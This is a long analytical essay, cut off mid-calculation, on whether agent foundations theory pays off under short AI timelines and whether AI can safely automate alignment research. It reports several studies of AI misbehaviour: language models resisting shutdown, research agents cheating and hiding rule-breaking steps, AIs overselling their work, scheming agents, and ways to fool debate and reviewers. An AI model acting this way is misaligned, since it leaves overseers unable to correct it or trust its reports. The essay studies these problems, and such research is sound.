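Relative to the comparison group, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% after the death, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise was gradual, and five years after the death it offset the fall. It was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by citations, and there was no clear rise in papers of below-average influence. The additional papers dealt with the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas, many from outside the subfield.

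The stars do not seem to have kept newcomers out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had sat on a panel awarding federal research grants in their last five years, and another three had edited a journal. But more newcomers arrived where the star had been especially eminent, and Azoulay and colleagues infer that these newcomers had been reluctant to challenge the star.

Planck was therefore partly right, at least about the life sciences. A dominant scientist can hold back new approaches, and the field changes direction after that person dies. But Soares's argument depends on a more specific claim, that new ideas have to wait for people who grew up with the old ones. The study suggests they don't, because most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive, and these scientists were not necessarily beginners. Of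 all the papers by people who had not worked with the star, only 1.24% came from scientists publishing for the first time. If experienced outsiders can supply the new approach, a field can try to recruit them now instead of waiting 25 years for its students to grow up.

Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the deaths of older ones made little difference, which one would not expect from Planck's remark. Azoulay and colleagues add that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary idea.

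None of this refutes Soares, because he is talking about much larger changes. The study covers ordinary progress in an established science, where the newcomers' papers did not overturn earlier work, so it does not measure how long it takes to replace a field's basic concepts. The researchers also warn against applying their results to fields that are organized differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. They suggest that fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change with less friction. If that is true of agent foundations, which is closer to pure mathematics than to biomedicine, a wait of 25 years would be harder to justify.

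## The view that theory is worth pursuing even if time is short

### The clock has been running

The 25 years in Soares's model start when the serial work starts, which for agent foundations was some time ago. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the founding agenda on 23 December, with six supporting papers on its main problems. If the serial work started that day, the 25 years will end in late 2039. Some of the ideas are much older. Soares and Fallenstein trace their questions about how an agent should model the world to work by Solomonoff in 1964 and Hutter in 2000. Counting from 1964, even a lag of 59 years, as long as the one from Bellman's book to AlphaGo, would have ended in 2023.

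But the lag starts when a theory is fully published, and the 2014 agenda is mostly a list of questions, unlike what Bellman had published by 1957. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a formal account of corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, "remains elusive". The lag started in 2016 for logical induction and may not have started yet for a theory of corrigibility.

The years that have already passed also help only if somebody was working on the theory during them, and agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for only a few. They therefore shorten the remaining wait least for the parts of the theory that nobody has written yet.

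### A bet on longer timelines

David Manheim, who distinguished four cases for this kind of work with Issa Rice, published a short defence of mathematical AI safety in 2023. He accepts that agent foundations is unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, and that neglecting work critical to the coming decade would be foolish. But he thinks Yudkowsky was premature to conclude that timelines are too short for agent foundations to matter.

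One of his reasons is that nobody knows how much time is left. People who say that alignment needs a full technical solution within years also assume that governments will fail to slow AI down. If they are wrong, foundational research has time to produce something. The value of theory then depends on how likely it is that there will be enough time.

Manheim adds that short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed. That is true, but they hurt slow approaches more. An experiment that takes six months can still help if AGI is five years away, while a theory that takes 25 years cannot.

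Manheim also argues that AGI may be the wrong deadline for theory. Approximate alignment, regulation and human oversight might be enough to control AI of roughly human ability without deep theory. He thinks these measures could work for a decade or, optimistically, two, but would fail against superintelligence. If AGI arrives in about 2032, the median in MIRI's poll, theory would be needed between 2042 and 2052, after Soares's 25 years from 2014 end in 2039. Theory gets this extra time only if superintelligence takes that long to follow AGI, which is doubtful if AGI speeds up AI research.

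A mathematician who replied to Manheim described alignment as a series of waves, in which solving one problem only lets you face the next. He compared agent foundations to the abstract mathematics that physicists came to rely on when studying scales too small for ordinary intuition. He thought it would be foolish to solve the first three waves and have nothing ready for the fourth.

Manheim also doesn't think that a shortage of money is holding back safety research on language models, or that the people suited to mathematical work would do equally well at machine learning. If he is right, theory takes little away from more urgent projects. *My research agenda in agent foundations* makes a more personal version of this argument. It says that one more person would usually do more good by slowing AI down, but gives a personal comparative advantage in theory as the reason to continue with it.

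Manheim also considers theory low-risk, because little of it helps make AI more capable. One reader was less sure, and had kept several ideas private for over a year in case they made AI more capable. The reader also pointed out that it is somewhat artificial to exclude dynamic programming, search and planning from agent foundations, and these have obviously made AI more capable. Soares and Fallenstein had conceded that progress on their agenda might make intelligent systems easier to design in general. Theory that has this effect could shorten AI timelines.

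### Naming problems before solving them

Manheim's remaining argument applies even if timelines are short. He says that many safety projects in machine learning are about problems that foundational researchers identified years earlier, so theory can be useful long before it is finished.

When readers asked for examples, Manheim gave two. The first was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. He said much of this work is a response to worries that future AI might deceive people. The second was goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. He linked this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. He added that the same kind of problem had inspired quantilizers, a proposal from agent foundations in which an agent picks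 at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

The main objection was that these examples show the usefulness of conceptual work, not mathematics. The early writing on deception and Goodhart's law described a danger in words, and machine learning researchers later studied it. Manheim was defending mathematical research, and his critic saw no reason in these examples to expect theorems to be equally useful.

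Manheim replied that the critic was reading "mathematical" too narrowly. He said that almost everything now happening in agent foundations is what people called mathematical AI research five to seven years earlier. He was happy for anyone to call it "foundational conceptual research" instead, since his point was that it had been fruitful and would probably continue to be.

This is a reasonable defence of the field, but it weakens the comparison with Bellman, whose equation became part of DQN's learning rule. Experimenters can act on a well-described danger at once, without any proof, so these examples don't indicate how soon a theorem becomes useful. Cases where trained systems came to use the mathematics itself are better evidence of that.

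### The shutdown problem

The 2014 agenda includes a small puzzle called the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an AI shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. Most goals give an AI a reason to stop others from pressing the button, because it can't achieve anything once it is switched off.

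The philosopher Elliott Thornley addressed the problem in papers from 2024 and 2025, proposing that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect up to three coins before shutdown, or up to ten if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary reward-seeking agent presses the button. Thornley's agent prefers three coins to two in the short game and ten to nine in the long one. It has no preference between the two games, so it has no reason to delay shutdown.

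*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to behave like this. Their agents move around a small grid and can lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The reward shrinks if an agent keeps choosing games of the same length, so an agent does best by varying the length and collecting as much as it can each time. The agents scored close to the maximum on both neutrality about length and usefulness within each length.

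These agents came at most two years after Thornley's papers, but twelve years after the agenda that posed the problem. Cullen and colleagues conclude only that their method may be promising, and agents that play a grid game are very different from language models.

The problem has meanwhile appeared in real systems. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks lead some of the most advanced language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning any record of an AI's actions into a shutdown test, cites their work, Thornley's work, and MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility. So researchers now test for a failure that theorists described more than a decade ago. But the citations don't show that the tests depended on the theory, since anyone might think to check whether an AI lets people switch it off.

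### The theorem that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether an agent can be good at many tasks without learning a model of how its environment works. Such a world model estimates how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state. Q-learning appears to work without one. The paper proves that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, in the sense that one can be reconstructed from the agent's choices alone.

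The proof gives a procedure for doing this. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. Someone asks the agent to pull the lever 100 times and make the door open either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two goals. A competent agent chooses the likelier one, so if the probability is 0.3, it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30. By repeating the request with different values of k, the questioner can estimate the probability without seeing anyone pull the lever.

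If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate is at most:

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ (delta) is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The guarantee gets tighter as n grows or δ shrinks. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the very next step need not know any of the probabilities, even if it is perfect.

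The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, has fixed rules, and can be observed completely by the agent. Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The procedure's average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

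Other researchers soon extended the result. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved versions for agents that act partly at random and for agents that see only part of their environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proved that if an agent lacks the required competence, its behaviour is also compatible with a different world model, so behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the right one.

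Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, started from an agent's Q-values instead of its choices. Q-learning adjusts the values to fit Bellman's equation, but their method keeps the values fixed and adjusts a world model to fit it. Values for a single goal may not be enough to determine the model, because two squares in a maze that are equally far from the exit have the same value. With several goals, the two squares can have different values for at least one of them.

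Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach four positions and then extracted its world model. Using only this model, they could plan nearly optimal movements towards a target speed, although the arm had been trained only to reach positions. Across networks of different sizes, the arms that scored better also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They have not tested the method on very large environments, and it works only for agents that learn Q-values.

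Richens and colleagues hoped that people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to make the agent safer, for example by checking its plans. None of these follow-ups does this for an AI system that people use.

The theorem has had more visible influence on how people build agents. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to models that cover only part of an environment. In simulated tabletop robotics, a language model predicted the results of only the actions the robot could carry out. This left fewer possibilities to search and earned higher rewards than using a full world model.

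The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models. The team trained language models to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions, using more than ten million recorded interactions. The evidence that this separate training helps comes from the team's own experiments, in which it improved agents on seven benchmarks. The training method doesn't come from the proof, and the theorem doesn't show that the training helps, since it implies that a capable agent will acquire a world model anyway.

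Within a year, a large AI developer was citing the theorem to justify its approach, though it did not use the proof as a method. The developer was trying to make agents more capable, which is some evidence against Manheim's claim that theory carries little risk.

### The dispute over a bridge to real systems

In August 2025, the agent foundations researcher Alex Altair wrote on LessWrong that he found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he considers them too dangerous to build for an experiment. He also doesn't think existing AI models show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He compared his work to the theory of computation, which people could develop without experiments once they had the idea of a computing machine.

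An anonymous commenter objected that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that wasn't, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. The commenter also asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents to apply to the first powerful AI if it explains nothing about humans or present AI systems. Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thinking from first principles produced relativity, information theory and the Turing machine. The first commenter replied that the physical theories succeeded only because scientists then tested them with experiments.

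Nate Showell made the criticism most directly, comparing agent foundations to string theory and pointing to its "persistent failure" to connect idealized models to real systems.

Altair replied that Showell had misunderstood his aim. He wanted a theory of agency in general that would make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for concrete ways to apply it. But after "three and change years" he had no such theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more.

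Cole Wyeth had expected, based on Solomonoff's theory of induction, that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting sequences that follow the theory's probabilities. He reported that they apparently are, and called this very loose evidence for the theory.

Showell's charge is too strong if the theorem of Richens and colleagues counts as agent foundations. The theorem had appeared two months earlier, and it leads from an idealized agent to a procedure that works on trained agents, though only small ones. It came from Google DeepMind, not MIRI's circle, but agent foundations researchers had worked on the same question. Richens and colleagues cite John Wentworth's discussion of the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. They argue that it proves much less, which would mean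 that a satisfactory theorem took 55 years.

Altair's approach is harder to defend if time is short. A theory that is applied to real systems only when it is nearly complete can't provide the early help that Manheim describes. By Altair's own account, the lag has not yet begun, because he has no theory to publish. Somebody with five years to work would do better to choose problems like shutdown, where within two years Thornley's definition was shaping how agents were trained.

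## The view that AI researchers will finish the theory, and the case against it

Choosing problems that people can finish in five years makes sense if people have to finish them. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that AI could take over instead. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems may soon do alignment research, at first alongside people and later on their own.
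2. How well people can direct these systems along a line of research depends on how well people already understand it.
3. Where people have worked nothing out, they have to rely more completely on the AI's judgement about what to pursue.
4. Unfinished theory is therefore worth producing now, even if people alone would need decades to make it practical.

The argument doesn't depend on the longer timelines that Manheim bets on, since it works even if capable AI researchers arrive next year. On this view, people only have to produce a theory clear enough for an AI to continue, rather than one that engineers can use. In Soares's model, people would do the first steps of a 25-year piece of serial work and AI would do the rest, presumably faster.

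The deadline also moves closer, because the human part has to be ready when capable AI researchers appear, probably some time before transformative AI. Nesov thinks this could leave years or only months.

He applies the argument to agent foundations and decision theory in particular. Interpretability and AI control (keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned) may become useful soon anyway, but theory might otherwise not become useful in time.

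Step 3 concerns safety as well as speed. An early AI researcher may be badly aligned or have strange ideas about what alignment requires. If people have already worked out part of a theory, they can ask the AI for the rest, and they have their own reasons to think that is a good request.

### Which work to do first

In a comment on Nesov's post, Kabir Kumar suggested that a more accurate title would say the value of long-horizon research lies in prompting future AIs. A theorist who agrees should choose the work that would most help a successor, which may not be the work closest to completion.

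Another commenter, who writes as Mis-Understandings, said a successor would most need a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. That favours research in which the hard part can come first. Nikola Jurkovic added that engineering-heavy projects should wait until AI has made engineering cheap.

The same reasoning applies to long proofs. A theorist with three years to spend could prove more theorems about an existing definition of corrigibility, or could write down what any definition would have to achieve, collect the cases it must get right, and record why earlier attempts failed. If AI becomes good at proofs, it can easily supply the theorems later, but it will have more trouble reconstructing what people wanted the definition for. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 to work on alignment theory using AI heavily, suggests that choosing good definitions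 may be the hardest part of mathematics.

One reader compared the situation to research on ageing. AI may eventually solve ageing, but much of the research consists of following slow processes for years, so the more of this data people collect now, the easier AI's job will be. The comparison supports Nesov less than it seems to, because nobody can speed up twenty years of observing patients, whereas an AI could in principle redo twenty years of theoretical thinking in less time. Early theory is therefore useful only if it gives later work a direction, and that direction could be a bad one.

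Another reader asked whether the argument would also justify early work on wild ideas, such as emulating a brain without scanning it. He suspected a superintelligence would have to do so much of the work that the human contribution would be negligible. ChristianKl replied that the key is still to tell good ideas from bad ones. The argument raises the value of every unfinished theory that an AI might complete, so a theorist still needs some other reason to prefer agent foundations.

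### Whose computers, and whose hours

Jurkovic worried mainly about who will choose the research. If AI researchers work inside AI companies, the companies' leaders will decide what the researchers work on, or will leave the decision to the AI. Theory that the leaders don't respect will then get no AI labour, and the human work on it will have been wasted. He concluded that theorists should put much of their effort into credibility, and should also position themselves so that companies would hire them to supervise AI agents.

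John Wentworth disagreed. He argued that no company stays ahead for long and that companies sell access to models close to their best, so outsiders can use those models for whatever they like. He thought theorists should learn to use AI researchers well and didn't need to persuade anyone at a laboratory.

Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies own the computing power. He expected them to keep more of it for themselves once AI can speed up research, so that outsiders would fall behind. Finishing alignment theory sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives sooner still. Wentworth replied that only one company has to keep selling, and doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power at all. Thane Ruthenis could imagine every leading company stopping public sales, for example because the models had become too useful for cyberwarfare. He also pointed out that if progress accelerates,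 being 90 days behind could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Events have given some support to both sides. Resolution is the kind of sponsor Jurkovic thought theory would lack. It includes agent foundations among the areas it is excited about, and it wants to raise an initial $100–150 million because it expects high automation to require a lot of model use. But its founders also expect that some of the most advanced models will not be generally available for significant periods, and they think companies may refuse to share them with outsiders whose security is weak. A small group of theorists would find it hard to make its security strong enough.

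Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but objected that writing it takes human time away from experiments with existing systems or from governance. He thought short timelines cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of about ten, though he gave no calculation. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists who accept the argument can carry on as before. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't identify a false step.

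Nobody answered him directly in that discussion, but Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, contains a reply. Cotton-Barratt argues that the skills an AI needs for alignment experiments overlap heavily with those it needs for making AI more capable, so AI companies will automate such experiments whether or not anyone concerned with safety pushes for it. This makes human hours spent on experiments less valuable over time, and makes deciding what the experiments should measure more valuable.

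There is already some sign of this on problems where progress can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents benchmarks for ten failures such as deception, and the agents found training methods that reduced all ten, though people had chosen the benchmarks. The reply doesn't cover governance, which Charbel-Raphaël also listed, because no one expects AI agents to negotiate a treaty in the theorists' place.

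### A bad inheritance, and an untrustworthy heir

Charbel-Raphaël also asked how sure anyone is that agent foundations is the right direction. If it isn't, handing it to AI could mean "entrenching bad ideas". He thought people might do better to hand over less and concentrate on guidance about method and verification.

Nesov's answer is implicit in step 3. An AI that inherits no theory still needs a starting point, and people would be trusting its judgement more. Whether that is worse than giving it a wrong theory depends on how the AI treats the theory. A wrong theory wastes some time if the AI examines it as one option among others, but if thousands of copies use it as the framework for everything they do, the mistake spreads to all their work. Charbel-Raphaël would prefer the AI to inherit something close to what Mis-Understandings recommended, so on this point the critic and the supporter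 would give a theorist much the same work.

The most serious doubt was whether the AI could be trusted. A commenter called Haiku wrote that the AI people want as a research assistant is misaligned and untrustworthy, and called the post "cope". Kajus was more sympathetic, but said the whole idea depends on being able to trust the future AI. Kumar thought the argument wrongly assumed that an AI able to help so much would have little agency. TAG replied that such an AI could have little agency, because current AIs have little.

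That reply dates from April 2025 and looks weaker now. The agents that Chen and colleagues used in 2026 chose their own methods and ran their own experiments for up to 48 hours. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work, including cases where an agent hid a step that broke the rules. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder form of the same problem, in which AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

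In a comment on handing alignment research to AI, Wei Dai described two dangers. The AI might not try very hard to solve the problem and try to look successful instead, or it might try but make innocent mistakes because it isn't good enough. Dai thought the second danger might be more serious, because people notice a lazy or dishonest assistant even on easy tasks, while an honest assistant that fails only at the hardest problems would produce solutions that look good to people and to itself.

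So a reply that deals only with the AI's motives is incomplete, because even a well-meaning AI researcher needs someone or something that can tell whether its theory is right.

### Three kinds of alignment work

How well anyone can tell depends on the kind of work. Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into three kinds:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, given some idea of what people are aiming for.
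- Conceptual research tries to improve that idea, and to work out how to achieve the aim and how to measure it.
- Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training.

He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. He counts designing a benchmark as conceptual work, although it usually happens during empirical research. Once a benchmark exists, an AI can try one method after another and see whether the score rises, but it can't tell from the score whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

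This is what he means when he says that conceptual research lacks a verifiable signal of progress. A new definition of agency might be a breakthrough or a dead end, and there may be no result to check it against, only people's opinions. This makes it hard to train an AI to do such work, because training needs something to reward. He suggests assembling good examples for training and building benchmarks for conceptual research. Somebody has to write the examples and judge the benchmarks, which gives today's theorists another way to help later AI systems.

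Cotton-Barratt also thinks that anyone who automates conceptual research well "should be approximately done" with alignment. An AI good at conceptual research could work out how to automate the other two kinds and judge how much confidence the resulting techniques deserve. Direct work doesn't bring these benefits. It might produce a perfectly safe system, but people would find it hard to be very confident of that, and the techniques could fail on the next generation. He also allows that people may become better at aligning systems than at measuring their alignment, in which case optimizing for the best available measure could produce worse systems than following a best guess.

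This argument depends heavily on AI doing conceptual work well, since work that merely impresses its readers would not leave anyone nearly done. If Cotton-Barratt is right, human theory also stays valuable for only a limited time, because an AI that does excellent conceptual work can clarify its own problems. Nesov's head start matters before then, when AI can do a great deal of research but its judgement is still doubtful.

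### How honest research could give a wrong answer

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute study that period in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), setting sabotage aside. Suppose a company has an AI agent that is not scheming, meaning that it isn't strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The company uses many copies of it, together with human researchers, to work out how to align the next agent. The copies and researchers finish with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company puts the new agent to work, and the new agent helps to assess its own successor.

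This can fail openly, when nobody finds a way to align the next agent and everyone knows it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a failure that nobody notices, in which the research looks convincing, the assessed risk is low, and the company deploys a misaligned AI.

Their explanation starts from a distinction that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, draws between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks them, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done well. Fuzzy tasks are not always a problem. It is difficult to define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people can reliably say whether a picture has a bus in it, so they can train an AI to do the same.

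The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. An AI trained on their approval would have learned to produce aether theories that they rated highly.

Bowkis and colleagues find several such tasks in alignment. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. One task is to judge what these substitutes imply about the real system, and another is to combine all the evidence into one estimate. A third is to steer the research, which includes deciding which directions deserve effort. Nesov wants people to prepare for this third task.

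Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI's mistakes will be harder to find, mainly because of how people train it. If an agent is prone to a hundred kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise ninety, training that rewards the reviewers' approval will discourage those ninety. It won't discourage the other ten, and it may encourage them if they make the work look better. Reviewers then find almost no mistakes and conclude that the agent has become reliable, even though it still makes the mistakes they can't recognise.

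Some mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers rarely look for mistakes they would never make themselves. They will also have far more to read, and some of the arguments may rest on concepts that no human understands.

### Ten papers that count as one

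Even research without mistakes can lead to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all assume the same wrong theory of how AI agents work, they all fail.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose people start out thinking the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't scheming. Ten independent papers multiply the odds against scheming by 2^10, or 1,024, which lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if all ten results follow from one shared assumption, and so carry no more information than a single paper, the odds only double and the probability is 33%. In that case, someone who treats the papers as independent will underestimate the probability by a factor of more than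 300, even if they have read every paper correctly.

AI makes this worse because many copies of one agent share the same training, so they tend to share blind spots. Human reviewers share biases too. Some links between papers are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others involve whole groups of papers in which no two appear related. The links can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter doesn't solve the problem, because people then have to trust its choice.

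This is also the most precise form of Charbel-Raphaël's worry about inherited theory. If people give every AI researcher the same framework, the AIs all share the assumption that it is right. Even a thousand results within agent foundations may then provide very little evidence about whether it was the right framework.

Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Physicists dropped the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. Alignment researchers won't be able to correct their mistakes this way if, as Yudkowsky argued, they get no second attempt. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts this with ordinary AI development, where revenue eventually shows whether a system works and a company that fails can try again. The commenter thought that making AI more capable might be easier to automate than making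 it safe, however much effort goes into safety.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons for expecting AI's errors to be worse than people's, but don't measure the errors of either. Leike is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* he admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025. But he thinks researchers can make much of alignment research measurable, and that decisions requiring taste take up only a small fraction of their time. People also need only a trustworthy AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and whose work they can still read, and don't need to align a superintelligence themselves.

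A reader replied that fuzzy judgement is spread throughout the job, so no one can isolate it and check it. An AI writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention. Bowkis and colleagues say the same about tasks that look crisp. If they are right, the share of time researchers spend on taste is a poor guide to how much their work depends on it.

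### Two remedies, both unfinished

People can't simply train an AI on their own verdicts about these tasks, because they can't rely on those verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

One approach is generalisation, which means training the AI on a related task that people can check and hoping that the skill carries over. For example, people might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns to design a test that really reveals dishonesty. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the AI learns to predict the results of bad tests. And if people can't judge the new test, they can't tell whether the skill has carried over. They would need either a theory good enough to predict when skills carry over or a better way to judge the new test directly.

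Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of that paper, gave an example of generalisation going wrong in an interview with 80,000 Hours. At DeepMind he worked on a model called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions properly, but it would write horribly racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks AI companies rely on this too much.

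The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Most versions break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person has to decide only the point on which their disagreement depends. Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in this approach. Some of the smaller questions still call for judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weak model apply to a strong one. And the existing methods have no satisfactory way of combining the answers when their uncertainties are linked, as with the ten papers.

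Debate also has a problem that turned up in an experiment with people. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes, whom he hired at OpenAI, had people argue about physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problems. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and fixed them one by one, until she reached one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated, false argument, and neither side knew where the flaw was. The honest debater could say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could demand to know where. Irving says there is still no good solution.

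He concludes in favour of theory because nobody can yet experiment on superintelligence, but a theorist can model one mathematically and ask whether a method of oversight would work in that model. He says nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that the methods in use would work as AI becomes more capable. Theorists therefore have a part in automating alignment research safely, as well as being among the researchers whose work AI might take over.

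In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith expects more help from experiments. He proposes, for example, keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. If they can, the oversight method they used lets people get good work from an AI in a subject they can't judge well themselves. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help readers find them. AI could run many such experiments. Carlsmith admits that they are harder in subjects like philosophy, where people seldom agree on the answer, and conceptual alignment research most resembles those subjects.

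### How much of agent foundations is crisp?

Proving a theorem is a standard example of a crisp task, so agent foundations might seem safer to hand over than most alignment research. Resolution's founders, who include Irving and Jacob Pfau, both of whom co-wrote the Bowkis paper, are betting on something like this. They believe that "theory unlocks higher automation", because a proof filters out bad ideas much better than an experiment does. A proof also eases the problem of correlated evidence, because a single valid proof establishes its conclusion from stated assumptions, without anyone having to weigh ten overlapping results.

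But someone still has to decide whether the assumptions hold for real systems. Resolution's founders expect their proofs to be about toy models, and say that further tests could add confidence even after a formal proof. They are not confident that automation will work in time.

Carlsmith groups mathematics with the natural sciences, as work that people have good methods of checking. Yet he lists attempts to formalise agency as conceptual research, along with the 2016 paper on logical induction, which is full of theorems. Anyone with the training can check the proofs, but a correct proof doesn't show that the theorem is about the right thing. The same is true of most results in agent foundations.

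| Work | What a proof or test can settle | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | An algorithm exists that meets the stated criterion | Whether the criterion captures good reasoning about unproved mathematics |
| Failures of AIXI variants that come from standing outside the world | The failures occur as formally stated | Whether the formal statements match what people were worried about |
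| Thornley's answer to the shutdown problem | Whether a trained agent is neutral about the length of the game | Whether neutrality of that kind would keep a powerful agent safe to switch off |
| The theorem that general agents contain world models | A competent agent's choices reveal how its environment works | Whether a model recovered in this way is enough to check the agent's plans for danger |

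The entries on the right are fuzzy, and people can get them wrong for a long time. If Richens and colleagues are right that the "good regulator" theorem proves less than people thought, rechecking its proof would not have revealed the mistake.

Computer-checked proofs don't remove this step. A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from its definitions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *Turing Agent* (2026), a system that formalises research in theoretical computer science, treats matching the formal claim to the informal one as a separate challenge from finding the proof. *MechAlign* (2026) describes a way to review finished formalisations, in which an AI agent traces the definitions and statements that a result depends on and looks for any that differ in meaning from the original. As AI produces more formal mathematics, people need more such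 review.

Those projects at least have a fairly precise informal claim to compare with. In agent foundations, researchers often start from a worry in ordinary language, such as that an AI might resist correction, and much of the work is turning it into a precise claim. David Africa, writing about strategy for the field, thinks AI can help brainstorm formalisations but can't yet replace human judgement about whether one captures the right concern. He didn't expect this to change within 18 months. He would therefore stop funding extra capacity to carry out research and spend the money on people with good judgement, while watching for a sudden improvement that would let AI automate formalisation too.

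However, a definition can sometimes fail in a way that everyone recognises. If a proposed definition of corrigibility counts an agent as corrigible even though it tricks people into pressing its shutdown button, a person can see within minutes that the definition is wrong. Searching for such counterexamples is close to a crisp task, and AI could do it on a large scale. The search works best if people have already written down the cases a definition must handle, which is the kind of preparation Nesov's argument favours. A definition that survives the search may still be wrong in a way nobody thought to test.

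## What filled the decades after Bellman

How much AI researchers could shorten the lag depends on what causes it. If applying Bellman's theory required faster computers, a thousand extra mathematicians would have made little difference. If the delay came from a missing idea, or from nobody noticing that two fields were working on the same problem, they might have eliminated most of it. TD-Gammon is the best case for distinguishing these causes, because Tesauro described its training in enough detail to work out how long it would have taken on older machines.

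### How much arithmetic TD-Gammon took

Most of the computing went into choosing moves. For each roll of the dice, the program tried every legal move and ran its network on the resulting position. The network multiplied each weight by a number and added up the products, so rating one position took about two operations per weight. The total is therefore:

operations = games × moves per game × legal moves per roll × weights × 2

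Version 2.1, which lost to Robertie by a single point, trained on 1.5 million games, according to a wiki history of the program, *TD Gammon*. It had 80 hidden units, the nodes between a network's input and its output, and Tesauro gives over 25,000 weights for a network of that size. With about 55 moves in a normal game and an average of about 20 legal moves per roll, the total is:

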